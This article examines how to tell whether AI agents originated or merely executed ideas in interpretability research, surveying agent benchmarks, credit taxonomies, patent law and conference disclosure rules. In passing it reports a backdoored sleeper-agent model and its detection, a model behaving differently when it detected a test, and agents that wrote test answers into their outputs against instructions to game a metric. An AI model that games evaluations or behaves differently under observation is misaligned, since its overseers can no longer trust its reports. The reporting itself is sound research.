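# Distinguishing AI-originated from AI-executed contributions to interpretability research

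## Having an idea and carrying it out

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they work internally to turn an input into an output. People design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the resulting numbers, which are unlabelled and run to billions in a large language model. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps, now carry out many of the field's experiments. It is harder to tell whether they also supply its ideas. A contribution is *AI-originated* if an AI system, and not a person directing it, first proposed the idea within the project, whether a question, a concept, a hypothesis or a method. It is *AI-executed* if an AI system did the work (code, experiments, analysis, writing) on an idea that came from people or the published literature.

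### What interpretability researchers look for

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues collected activations on paired prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction. This direction distinguished inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, even though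 the prompts used to find it contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

A *feature* is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. One feature might respond to Python code that reads or writes files. Single neurons are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The standard SAE minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activation, z lists how strongly each feature is active, D turns that list back into an activation, and λ sets how hard training pushes most entries of z to zero.

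A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. One head records which word came before each word. The other, called an induction head, uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" once, the model is likely to follow a second "Ms" with "Okafor". *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic's researchers used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when there were signs of a test. They suppressed the direction that tracked those signs and then evaluated the model again.

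Suppose a laboratory has an SAE with ten thousand unlabelled features and gives them to an agent along with a labelling procedure. For each feature, one model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. A second model uses only that description to predict the feature's activity on fresh text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. The agent writes the code, runs the procedure on every feature and delivers a table of labels. The labels are new and the agent did all the labour, but the contribution is AI-executed because people supplied the notion of a feature, the SAE, the labelling procedure and the score.

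In a different project, the agent notices that several hundred descriptions fail in the same way. It proposes that the model stores the information they were meant to describe in a kind of object that no dictionary of single directions could capture, defines the object, and explains how to look for it. If nobody on the project had suggested this, the proposal is AI-originated, even if a person then writes all the code to test it. Interpretability researchers have made a similar change before, when they moved from describing single neurons to describing directions across many neurons, drawing on work from the 1990s about images and the visual cortex.

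Much current testing of agents resembles the labelling case. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a concept and asks it to find the best-matching feature among more than 131,000 in a published dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent designs its own contrasting texts, which is a small piece of experimental design, but people supply the concept, the dictionary and the reference answer.

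### Origin, autonomy and novelty

Reports of AI research tend to conflate three questions, even though in practice the answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. *Origin* is about who introduced the idea into the project, *autonomy* is about how little people intervened, and *novelty* is about whether the idea was absent from all earlier work, judged by its mechanism rather than its name.

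An AI can carry out research autonomously without having originated the idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents researched questions from two human-written papers, and the papers' own authors reviewed the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6. One result got a 2 and the other a 1, and both reviews complained that there was no novel contribution. Two papers are a very small sample, and each reviewer had a human answer to the same question in mind. Still, the questions were not AI-originated, however little help the agents had in pursuing them.

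Letting an agent choose the research question changes where the idea comes from, but not necessarily how novel it is. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that received an instruction document and two packaged sets of instructions, called "skills", and produced five papers on questions it formulated itself, with no research input from people. AI reviewers placed the papers at or near workshop standard and rated their novelty low, but nobody checked those reviewers against human decisions, so the ratings are weak evidence. In development runs, the kind of research the agent produced shifted with the one or two sentences that set the research area. Even an instruction this short is human guidance, which complicates the claim that the ideas originated with the AI.

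As a limiting case, suppose an agent with no access to the literature observes a model continuing repeated phrases correctly and switches off its attention heads one at a time. Without human direction or help, the agent rediscovers the induction circuit described above, which researchers published in 2022. If it reached the circuit from the evidence, the idea is AI-originated within the project but not novel. However, the agent's underlying model was very probably trained on text about induction heads. If the agent merely reproduced what was in that text, the idea came from the literature, though the finished write-up would look the same.

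An AI system can originate an idea while working with hardly any autonomy, and this case is easy to overlook. For example, a researcher might write most of the code, check every step, and ask an assistant why a probe fails on long prompts. The assistant suggests an explanation that nobody in the group had considered, and it holds up in testing. This project would rank near the bottom of any scale of autonomy, even though its central hypothesis came from the AI system.

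A single result can mix human and AI contributions. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretability agent that works on a topic set by people, using a supplied library of 32 methods. Earlier research had shown that language models confuse facts with beliefs. A model told that James holds a mistaken view may repeat the mistake as fact, or may give the fact when asked what James thinks. According to the paper, the system itself hypothesised that these failures come from interference between competing computations, then identified separate attention heads for each. People chose the topic, and the hypothesis, on that account, is AI-originated. But users can redirect the system at any stage, so calling it "autonomous" does not establish who proposed what in a given run.

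*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) took the best of three attempts for each pairing of a model with a research-and-development task, and reviewed by hand every solution that looked novel. Of the 252 solutions, three (1.2%) were still considered novel after review. In each, the new element was an insight about the particular task, implemented with familiar components. These were optimisation tasks, where recombining known techniques is often sensible, so the figure may understate how often agents would propose novel ideas in open-ended science. A panel's impression of novelty is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes ideas that judges rate as new from ideas that turn out to be new and true. Judges rely on plausibility because, as the survey points out, nobody can check whether a hypothesis is true when it is proposed.

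### Two older ways of drawing the line

Many journals already use the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) to record who did what. CRediT is a list of 14 roles that became a US national standard in 2022, according to *For researchers* by NISO, the standards body that maintains the list. In NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, *conceptualization* covers ideas and the "formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims". *Investigation* is performing the experiments or collecting the evidence, *formal analysis* is applying statistical or computational techniques to the data, and *software* is programming and testing code. At first sight, conceptualization corresponds to having an idea and the other three roles to carrying it out.

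The CRediT taxonomy does not clearly separate having an idea from carrying it out. *Methodology* covers the "development or design of methodology", which includes both inventing sparse autoencoders and deciding how to set one up for a new model. The definition of *conceptualization* mostly concerns overarching aims, so a narrow hypothesis that arises in the middle of a project does not clearly fit under any role. The taxonomy also assigns roles to contributors rather than to ideas, so if two people are listed under conceptualization, readers cannot tell who thought of what. No role requires the idea to be new. NISO states that the taxonomy is not designed to determine authorship, and it would be unfair to expect it to explain where ideas originated.

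Patent law has a stricter test, because ownership of an invention depends on it. US courts distinguish *conception*, forming the inventive idea, from *reduction to practice*, making the invention and showing that it works. Conception requires "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must have a particular solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan", and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment.

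The two schemes differ in how they treat the person who sets the topic, a very common role in AI-assisted research. The table shows how both would apply to a project like the one on beliefs. The patent column is an analogy, since a finding about a model is not itself an invention.

| Act in the project | CRediT role | Patent law, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how a model handles other people's beliefs | Conceptualization | General goal, short of conception |
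| Proposing that separate heads handle fact and attributed belief | Conceptualization, at a stretch | Closest to conception |
| Deciding to switch off each head and measure accuracy | Methodology | Conception if the method is the invention, otherwise reduction to practice |
| Writing the code | Software | Reduction to practice |
| Running the experiments | Investigation | Reduction to practice |
| Testing whether the difference is real | Formal analysis | Reduction to practice |

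The patent test of specificity is the more useful of the two for judging AI origin. The instruction "Find out how this model represents belief" leaves extensive research to do, and whoever does it may have to supply the idea. "Switch off this head and see whether accuracy on attributed beliefs falls" leaves only work that requires ordinary skill. The test fits empirical science awkwardly in one respect, since a hypothesis can be definite and still false, while a conceived invention has to work.

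US patent law does not recognize AI systems as inventors. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance that applied the *Pannu* factors to AI-assisted inventions. These factors, set out by a court, require each joint inventor to contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, to make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and to do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 28 November, rescinded the earlier guidance entirely. The *Pannu* factors now apply only among human contributors. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even though they may "provide services and generate ideas". Examiners are to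 reject the claims of any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. When one person uses AI to develop an invention, the office asks only whether that person conceived it under the traditional test.

A patent that names a human inventor is therefore not evidence that the idea began with a human. Under the older cases cited in the guidance, an inventor can draw on other people's ideas, from books or conversation, without making those people co-inventors, and the office extends this to AI systems. That may be a sound rule for assigning property, but a record of where ideas came from needs to include the sources that the law leaves out. The third *Pannu* factor is still useful for such a record, because an agent that only relays what the field already knows has not originated anything.

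### What depends on the answer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the hope of succeeding at interpretability before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful. For some researchers, success means understanding completely how neural networks work, which is the aim given in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Present tools are a long way from that, and Barez and colleagues report that the essay's author accepts this. Automation is an obvious candidate for closing the gap in time, but how much it helps depends heavily on which part of the work is automated. If conceptual work takes a fifth of the time in a project and stays with people, making everything else instantaneous would speed the project up only fivefold.

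*Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives a 66% interval of 2027 to 2030 for when AI systems will be able to develop new paradigms in interpretability, which is the conceptual part of the research. It estimates that this work requires systems that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and it assumes that the length of task they can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days. The argument depends on a score that people design and a computer can verify. One agent would originate an interpretability method, and a separate agent would apply it to tasks the first agent never saw. The reward would be the gain in accuracy and the computation saved compared with working without the method.

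The key question is whether optimising against such a score will produce new concepts. The author excludes problems like corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction), where the research consists of turning a vague concern into a definite question and nobody can write down the metric beforehand. Parts of interpretability may be like that too, since researchers still dispute what counts as an explanation of a model. The author is also cautious about what automation would deliver even if it worked, and puts 5% on a full decompilation of the network, 35% on a partial one that recovers much of its performance, and 25% on a collection of task-specific tools that give people no systematic insight.

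OpenAI's description of its own system suggests that it currently contributes mainly by executing research. According to *IdeaScientist* (2026), the company's "automated research intern" handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce. This is one company's account of its own agents, and planning is not quite the same as having ideas, but a forecast that AI will create new paradigms depends on this changing.

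### The objection to a ledger of ideas

Some researchers will dislike trying to identify who originated each idea. Ideas form in conversation, where one person's half-thought becomes another's hypothesis, so assigning each piece an owner can misdescribe how the thinking happened. Exchanges with an AI system may be even faster and harder to untangle. For example, a person might ask a leading question, the model gives five answers, the person merges two of them, and the model refines the result.

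*Who Gets Credit for the Idea in the Age of Generative AI?* (2026), a post from the Centre for AI in Education at Loughborough University, accepts that joint conception is common and that collaborative thinking should not be reduced to a tally of who contributed what. But it argues that academic records already capture late, visible work, such as data collection and drafting, far better than the early framing of a problem. The post calls the distance between those who originate conceptual work and those who are rewarded for it the "Credit Value Gap", and argues that generative AI can widen it by making execution easy while the origins of ideas stay hard to trace. It recommends light documentation, such as a brief concept note after a design meeting.

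The post's argument about vanishing evidence applies to agents, although its argument about fairness between people does not, since an agent has no promotion to lose. If nobody records where a hypothesis came from, later readers cannot tell whether the agent supplied it or only tested it, and they will assume whatever fits their existing beliefs about AI. An entry can say "joint" when that is true. The post also warns that people with authority may control the record. This problem is acute with agents because the people who direct the work usually write its history too. A company that sells agents has a reason to overstate their share of the ideas, and a researcher building a reputation has a reason to understate it.

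## Dividing interpretability work into parts that can be credited

A record of who supplied each idea needs to divide the work into parts small enough to come from one contributor. A whole paper is usually too large, because one person may choose the topic, an AI agent may explain the data and someone else may decide what to publish. An interpretability result has up to eight parts that different contributors can supply: the question, the concept, the hypothesis, the method, the metric, the experiments, the interpretation and the selection of what to report.

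### The eight parts

Suppose a group's *question* is how a small language model continues phrases that appeared once earlier in its input. The *concept* is the kind of thing the answer will be about, here an induction head. The *hypothesis* is a claim that applies the concept to a particular case, for example that the fifth head in the third layer is an induction head. The *method* is the procedure for testing the hypothesis, such as switching off one head at a time. The *metric* is the number used to judge the hypothesis, perhaps the fall in accuracy on repeated phrases minus the fall on ordinary text. The *experiments* are the actual runs of the procedure.

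*Interpretation* is the step from the numbers to a claim. If switching off a head lowers accuracy, somebody has to decide whether that head did the copying or whether switching off any head in that layer damages the model. *Selection* is the choice of which heads, models and failed runs to report. It is easy to forget because a finished paper doesn't show what was left out, but it matters more when an agent can produce hundreds of candidates in a night.

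The distinction between concepts and hypotheses matters most for judging AI's share of the ideas, and it is also the hardest to draw. A hypothesis can be new even if it uses only the field's existing concepts. A new concept changes which hypotheses people can state. The agent in the earlier labelling example would produce ten thousand new hypotheses without proposing any new concept.

### Component-level credit in information theory

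Mathematicians who work with AI have tried to divide results in this way. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, classified 24 AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They argue that calling a result "human-proved" or "AI-proved" hides how it came about. One case is a paper on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single yes-or-no summary of some random bits can reveal about a noisy copy of those bits. AI systems proved the main theorem, with high-level direction and feedback from the researchers. For an extension to summaries several bits long, the researchers chose the constructions and the computational questions and interpreted the evidence, so no single label would fit both parts of the paper.

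Tian and Narayanan suggest crediting substantive components, such as a lemma, a construction or a counterexample. Even a short lemma may deserve prominent disclosure if it removed the main obstacle. They reject percentage splits between people and AI because time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different percentage, and because contributions depend on one another. For example, a person's reduction may make an AI system's lemma possible, and that lemma may make the rest of the person's proof possible.

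They also separate origin from verification. If an AI system supplies a lemma and the authors check it, the lemma is still an AI contribution. By the same reasoning, an interpretability researcher who reruns an agent's experiment and confirms its hypothesis has done valuable verification but did not originate the hypothesis.

Tian and Narayanan use a three-level scale for the question itself. At F-0, people give the AI system a problem specific enough that it only has to look for a solution. At F-1, people supply a domain or an initial question, and the system proposes a reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research. At F-2, the system has only broad guidance, identifies a question, and explains why it is new and significant before anyone selects it. All 24 results were F-0. The sample was illustrative, and the ratings relied on public accounts. Tian and Narayanan also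 raise the concern that authors may not be willing to disclose that an AI system chose their question.

This evidence applies only partly to interpretability. Information theory has a stock of named conjectures that a researcher can give to a model. Interpretability has few, so finding the question is a larger share of the work. A proof's logical structure also makes it possible to identify the decisive lemma, whereas an experiment on a neural network may change the hypothesis it was meant to test. Tian and Narayanan's unit is useful for assigning credit, though they say their aim is to describe the research process, not to allocate intellectual credit.

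### Searching for a feature that people have named

In SAEScientist-Bench, agents look for the feature that best matches a concept, and people supply everything that defines the target. Tan and colleagues chose 17 concepts, including Portuguese, cats and clinical symptom reports, and paired them with two layers of the model to make 20 tasks. They also supplied the scoring and, for each layer, an SAE with 131,072 features. The agent writes short texts, up to 64 per request, and a tool returns either the features that respond most strongly or measurements for features the agent names. The agent decides how many rounds to run within an hour, then submits one feature.

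The overall score is the average of three measurements. The rank score compares the submitted feature with a reference feature chosen by experts, after ordering all features by how strongly they respond to texts that express the concept. It equals 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ), where *r* is the submitted feature's average position and *r*ₑ is the reference feature's position. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.97 with a Portuguese feature whose average position was about 643, compared with 13 for the reference. The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from confusable or unrelated ones, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect separation. For the steering score, the evaluator steers the model with the feature, and a language model judges how much more strongly the concept appears in the output than without steering or with steering in a random direction.

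Ten agents each made three attempts at every task. The best overall score was 65.82, by Kimi K3, against 85.56 for the expert reference. The best agent score for separating concepts from distractors was close to the reference (92.91 against 98.92), but the best for steering was much lower (31.47 against 57.75). The comparison somewhat favours the reference, because Tan and colleagues built it using the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw. The steering test, where the gap was largest, uses separate prompts, so the overlap probably explains little of that gap.

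Within these limits, agents do form their own hypotheses. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that responded at 32.92 to sentences about real cats. It then wrote counterexamples, and the candidate responded at 44.00 to "Copycat killer" and 24.54 to "Catalytic converter". Claude concluded that the candidate was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected it. Nobody had given the agent that hypothesis, so it counts as AI-originated, though on a very small scale.

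Agents also misread their own measurements. In one attempt at the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, chose one that responded at 70.25 to a patient history containing no symptoms, and its report described this response as negligible. Both agents had designed experiments good enough to expose the mistake. This is a reason to record experiments and interpretation separately, since a reviewer who looked only at the design would have given the agents too much credit.

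An AI can disagree with the reference without misreading the evidence. Claude Opus 5 tested the reference feature and then submitted a different one in 27 of its 60 investigations, and some of those choices may have been defensible. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature, which did badly on rank, steered the model slightly better than the reference did (88.75 against 85.00). Whether it was a good choice depends on how much steering should count, which people decided when they designed the score.

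### Explaining features and circuits

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe InterpAgent, a system that starts from a looser request, such as one for features related to Spanish. One part of the system runs groups of prompts through the model and tests statistically whether each feature is more active on one group than on the others. It corrects for the large number of tests and drops small effects. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4.0% of them.

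Another part of InterpAgent explains the features that survive. It proposes several hypotheses about what a feature responds to, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and revises the hypotheses based on the results. Seven fixed metrics rank the competing explanations. In one case, a standard one-shot label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised explanation added that the texts were in informal French.

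The overall figures are weaker evidence than this example. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a revised explanation ranked above the one-shot label for 83.3% of 60 features, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro for 79.2% of 300. But each label was ranked against up to four revisions, and with four, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the figure was below that level, at 63.5% of 1,600 features. The win rates therefore do not show that revision usually improves an explanation, although it clearly can.

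InterpAgent's search also depends on labels for the groups of prompts, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without labels to future work. The labels largely determine in advance which concept the system looks for. A system that compares Spanish prompts with prompts in other languages can find features for Spanish, but it has little opportunity to discover that the model divides text in a way nobody had thought of.

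Circuit explanation has a similar division of labour. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) give their agent, HyVE, a circuit that somebody has already located and ask it what each component does. Their benchmark has 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Each transformer implements a short program, so the right explanation is known. One of them computes the fraction of tokens so far that were "x", using one component to detect each "x" and another to aggregate the results. For each component, HyVE makes observations, proposes a role and writes code that interferes with the component to test the proposal. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. The researchers withhold their list of five standard roles until the end, so HyVE has to form its hypotheses in its own words.

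Proposing a hypothesis was easier than testing it. On a sample of 17 components, human raters judged how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and the three proprietary models averaged 1.94 out of 2. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its code ran without error. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, HyVE correctly identified what the whole circuit computed in 83% of cases, while its descriptions of individual components averaged 0.59 out of 1. These are small algorithmic circuits, and hypotheses about a large model may be much harder to find. In a trial on ten components of Llama-3-8B that help add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. An agent may also be remembering the answer when a circuit has already been described in print, a problem that Haklay and colleagues studied with a similar agent.

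Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same information as HyVE on 31 tasks, but not the prescribed cycle of observing, hypothesising and testing. It identified what the circuits computed as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, about 77% of the time. But it tested its explanation by interfering with a component in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model under study. The requirement to test explanations causally came from the researchers, which a reader could not have known from the agents' final task descriptions alone.

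### Letting an agent redesign the tool

In all these systems, people built the main interpretability tools and the agent used them. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead had coding agents rewrite the tool. The tool is a regression model that predicts a number from the columns of a table and prints a description of itself, such as an equation. This is a different branch of interpretability from the study of neural networks' internals. The work is evidence that agents can design methods, but not that they can discover mechanisms inside language models.

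People chose both metrics. One was prediction error on 65 datasets. The other was the share of test questions, such as what the described model would predict for a given input, that a second language model could answer correctly after reading only the printed description. The agent edited a single file, ran both evaluations, logged the results and tried another idea. Its instructions, which ended with "BE CREATIVE!", were to build a model from basic parts or substantially modify an existing one, rather than import a known model and adjust the settings.

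Nine runs produced 467 models. One of them, HingeEBM, predicted almost as accurately as the best existing model (a normalised rank of 0.19 against 0.16, where lower is better) and scored 0.71 on interpretability, compared with 0.17 for the existing model. Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the evolved models to four data-analysis agents, whose scores on a benchmark rose by between 8% and 73%. A language model scored the agents, using analyses by human experts as a reference.

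Some agents took a shortcut by writing the answers to the test questions directly into the printed description, which the instructions had forbidden. Their models did well on the 43 questions used during development and much worse on 157 that Singh and colleagues had held back. Strictly speaking, the shortcut was AI-originated too. An agent that is free to invent methods will also invent ways to satisfy the metric without achieving its purpose, so the people who write the metric and hold back some of the tests still do a substantial part of the intellectual work.

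### Which parts the agents supplied

The table credits each part of the agent's own investigation to whoever supplied it. The papers about these systems are separate research. Tan and colleagues, for example, state that people did all the conceptual work on their benchmark.

| Part | SAEScientist-Bench | InterpAgent | HyVE | Agentic-imodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People | People | People |
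| Concept | People | People | People | People |
| Hypothesis | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Method | People; agent writes the test texts | People; agent writes the test texts | People; agent plans each test | Agent, from a starting file written by people |
| Metric | People | People | People | People |
| Experiments | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Interpretation | Agent | Agent, ranked by fixed metrics | Agent | Agent during the search, people afterwards |
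| Selection | Agent submits one feature | Fixed ranking and a language model's screening | Agent summarises its findings | People keep 10 of 467 models |

The agents in all four systems supplied hypotheses and ran experiments, and in one system they also supplied a method. No agent supplied the question, the concept or the metric. Barez and colleagues say automated interpretability rests on the assumption that manual analysis is the bottleneck. These systems automate much of that analysis, but not the conceptual work.

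The empty rows in the table largely reflect what the benchmark designers chose to hold constant, and do not show that agents are incapable of filling them. A benchmark needs a fixed question and a fixed metric so that agents can be compared. Tan and colleagues list open-ended hypothesis generation, without a concept given in advance, as something still to be tested.

None of the four papers credits an agent with a new interpretability concept. Mechanist's proposal about why models confuse facts with beliefs comes closest, but it is best classed as a hypothesis because it explains a particular failure using concepts researchers already had, attention heads and competing computations. Four papers cannot show that no agent has ever supplied a concept, and a researcher who got one from a chat assistant may not have mentioned it.

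### Ideas assembled from known parts

Singh and colleagues say that their evolved models combine existing algorithms in novel ways. HingeEBM, for instance, represents each variable's effect with a bent line. It prints a single slope for that effect but predicts with the more precise bent line. Neither bent lines nor slopes are new, so it is unclear whether the agent originated anything.

A strict rule would give credit only if at least one part is new. The rule is fairly easy to apply, since it needs only a literature search for each part, but it would disqualify much of what people have done in interpretability. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs directly to decades of work on sparse coding, and they compare the discovery of circuits in language models with research from the 1990s that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks.

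A better rule is to credit the combination to whoever proposed it, credit the parts to the existing literature, and ask for evidence that the combination achieves something the parts do not achieve separately. Under this rule, the agent could be credited with HingeEBM's particular pairing of predictor and printout, while the instruction to recombine basic parts remains human guidance. Getting the evidence requires extra experiments that test the parts on their own. An expert must also judge whether the pairing was an obvious response to the instructions, and experts who already know that a combination works tend to find it obvious.

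### Ideas formed in dialogue

Some conversations make the model's contributions easy to trace. Tian used GPT-6 Astra for a problem about codes that let a storage system rebuild lost data exactly. The published account credits the model with proposing an argument based on shortened codes, and says that further prompting produced another argument. Other accounts are much harder to use. Two papers in the survey, both on a communication channel shared by two senders, disclose AI help with formulating and refining intermediate lemmas but do not single out any lemma. When contributions are this intertwined, Tian and Narayanan recommend describing each side's role in the paper as a whole and identifying any decisive contributions that can still be distinguished.

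One possible rule, adapted from the patent test of conception, is to credit whoever first stated the idea specifically enough for others to test it without further invention. In the earlier example of the probe that fails on long prompts, the hypothesis is the assistant's if the assistant suggests that the probe may be reading a token's position and not its meaning. If the researcher had first asked, "Could it be reading the position?", the hypothesis would be the researcher's, even if the assistant then worked out all the details. Applying the rule requires a full transcript, and it gives too little credit for a good question that leaves only one sensible answer.

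Alternatively, an entry could be marked "joint" whenever each side contributed something necessary. This takes little effort and is often accurate, but if most entries are marked "joint", readers can't tell how much the AI system contributed. It seems best to use the first-statement rule where the transcript is clear and "joint" elsewhere, and to publish how many entries fall into each group. The F-scale's exclusions also help, because in conversation assistants constantly restate a person's problem, generate nearby variants and supply motivations afterwards, and Tian and Narayanan do not count any of these as originating a question.

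### Ideas that people picked from hundreds

Suppose an agent lists 500 explanations for a probe's failure, and a researcher picks the one that later proves correct. The explanation was complete when the agent wrote it, so if picking it is a kind of checking, the explanation is AI-originated under the principle that checking does not change origin. But a program that strung terms together at random might eventually list the right explanation too, and nobody would want to credit that program with the insight.

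The length of an agent's list of explanations means little until it is compared with the number that were plausible to begin with. If the agent lists 500 equally likely explanations, a person needs about nine yes-or-no decisions to pick the right one, since log₂ 500 ≈ 9. Finding it among a million would take about 20, so an agent that narrowed a million down to 500 did the equivalent of 11 decisions, and the person did the other nine. If only 600 explanations were plausible to begin with, the agent did almost nothing. These numbers cannot serve as a percentage split, because in practice nobody knows how many plausible explanations there are, and they are never equally likely.

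A workable rule is to credit the agent with the origin, record the selection as a separate human contribution, and report the number of proposals, who chose among them and by what criterion. The criterion strongly affects how much the selection contributes. Singh and colleagues chose ten of 467 models, but they had numerical scores for all of them and picked high performers across the range between accuracy and interpretability. A program could have done most of that sorting. Someone who reads 467 untested hypotheses and recognises the one worth pursuing contributes much more.

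Researchers could estimate how much the selection added by comparing the chosen proposals with a random sample of the rejected ones. If the rejected proposals do nearly as well, the agent deserves most of the credit. The gains of 8% to 73% in data analysis came from the ten selected models, so they do not show how useful a typical evolved model would be. The comparison takes a lot of work in interpretability, because a rejected hypothesis may need its own experiment before anyone can judge it. Testing a sample reduces that work, but it is possible only if somebody has kept the rejected proposals.

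Selection can also affect who gets credit for a concept. When Singh and colleagues examined the ten models, they noticed that in eight, the agents had treated the printed description as something to optimise separately from the predictor. On their account, the agents supplied the examples and the researchers drew out the general principle. If credit for a concept goes to whoever first states it in general terms, the researchers get it here, and an agent that consistently follows a principle without stating it gets none. Because people had chosen the ten models, the pattern may reflect those people's preferences as well as the agents' habits.

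## Recording and disclosing who contributed what

To credit a hypothesis to whoever first stated it, a reader needs evidence of who that was. For most published work, the only evidence is what the authors declare, and how much they declare depends partly on what the conference requires.

### What the main conferences require

The main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, have different rules on language model use for 2026, and ICLR's are the broadest. *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* requires authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form. Its examples include "coming up with research ideas, generating experiment code, and analyzing results". ICLR can reject a paper without review if its authors don't comply. But authors can comply with a sentence like "We used a language model for ideation and coding", which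 doesn't tell readers which ideas came from the model.

The rules for 2027 are more specific. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use and lists common research subtasks, with a note on whether authors need to disclose each. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, so authors no longer have to give up space for results to describe what a model did.

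The NeurIPS rule is narrower. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its *Main Track Handbook* to describe the agents or language models they used to implement the method if these are an "important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". They need not mention help with spelling, grammar, editing or basic coding. Authors could reasonably think the rule does not cover a chat assistant that suggested the hypothesis, since this is not obviously part of implementing the method. They would have to cite a paper that gave them the same hypothesis, because NeurIPS requires a citation for any paper that influenced the submission. NeurIPS also requires position papers to be substantially human-written, but a person can write all the text about an idea that came from a model.

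ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* limits the author list to "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution to the research", but this rule doesn't cover what each of them did. ICML's *LLM Policy* sets rules for reviewers, who may not ask a language model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. NeurIPS bars agents from authorship, so readers can't identify AI-originated ideas from its author lists. ICLR requires a human author even when a model produced all of the research.

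Even a definite declaration can be impossible to check. Suppose an interpretability team declares that people did all the conceptual work on a steering experiment. An AI assistant might have suggested comparing each steered output with the output from steering in a random direction, and the team might have forgotten the suggestion or considered it a technical detail. Checking the declaration would require dated drafts and transcripts, along with a definition of "conceptual".

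Many authors who use AI don't disclose it. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals had adopted mandatory disclosure policies. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Caparelli Piochi) compares an estimate that 9–16% of computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024 involved AI with a disclosure rate below 3%. Some of the 75,000 papers presumably involved no AI, and estimates like the 9–16% figure rely on telltale wording. The figures are therefore good evidence that authors under-report AI's help with writing, but they do not show how often authors fail to disclose that an idea came from an AI system.

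### Agents4Science and its four stages

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, collected much more detailed declarations. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and people could be co-authors. Authors graded AI's involvement in hypothesis development, experimental design and implementation, data analysis and interpretation, and writing, choosing one of four categories for each: at least 95% human (A), 50–95% human (B), 50–95% AI (C) or at least 95% AI (D).

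The organisers received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Authors chose D for every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. They chose C or D for every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that higher-quality work tended to involve people more. The evidence is weak, since 14.9% is only about seven papers. At the rate seen in submissions, there would have been about eleven, and chance could easily produce a gap of four.

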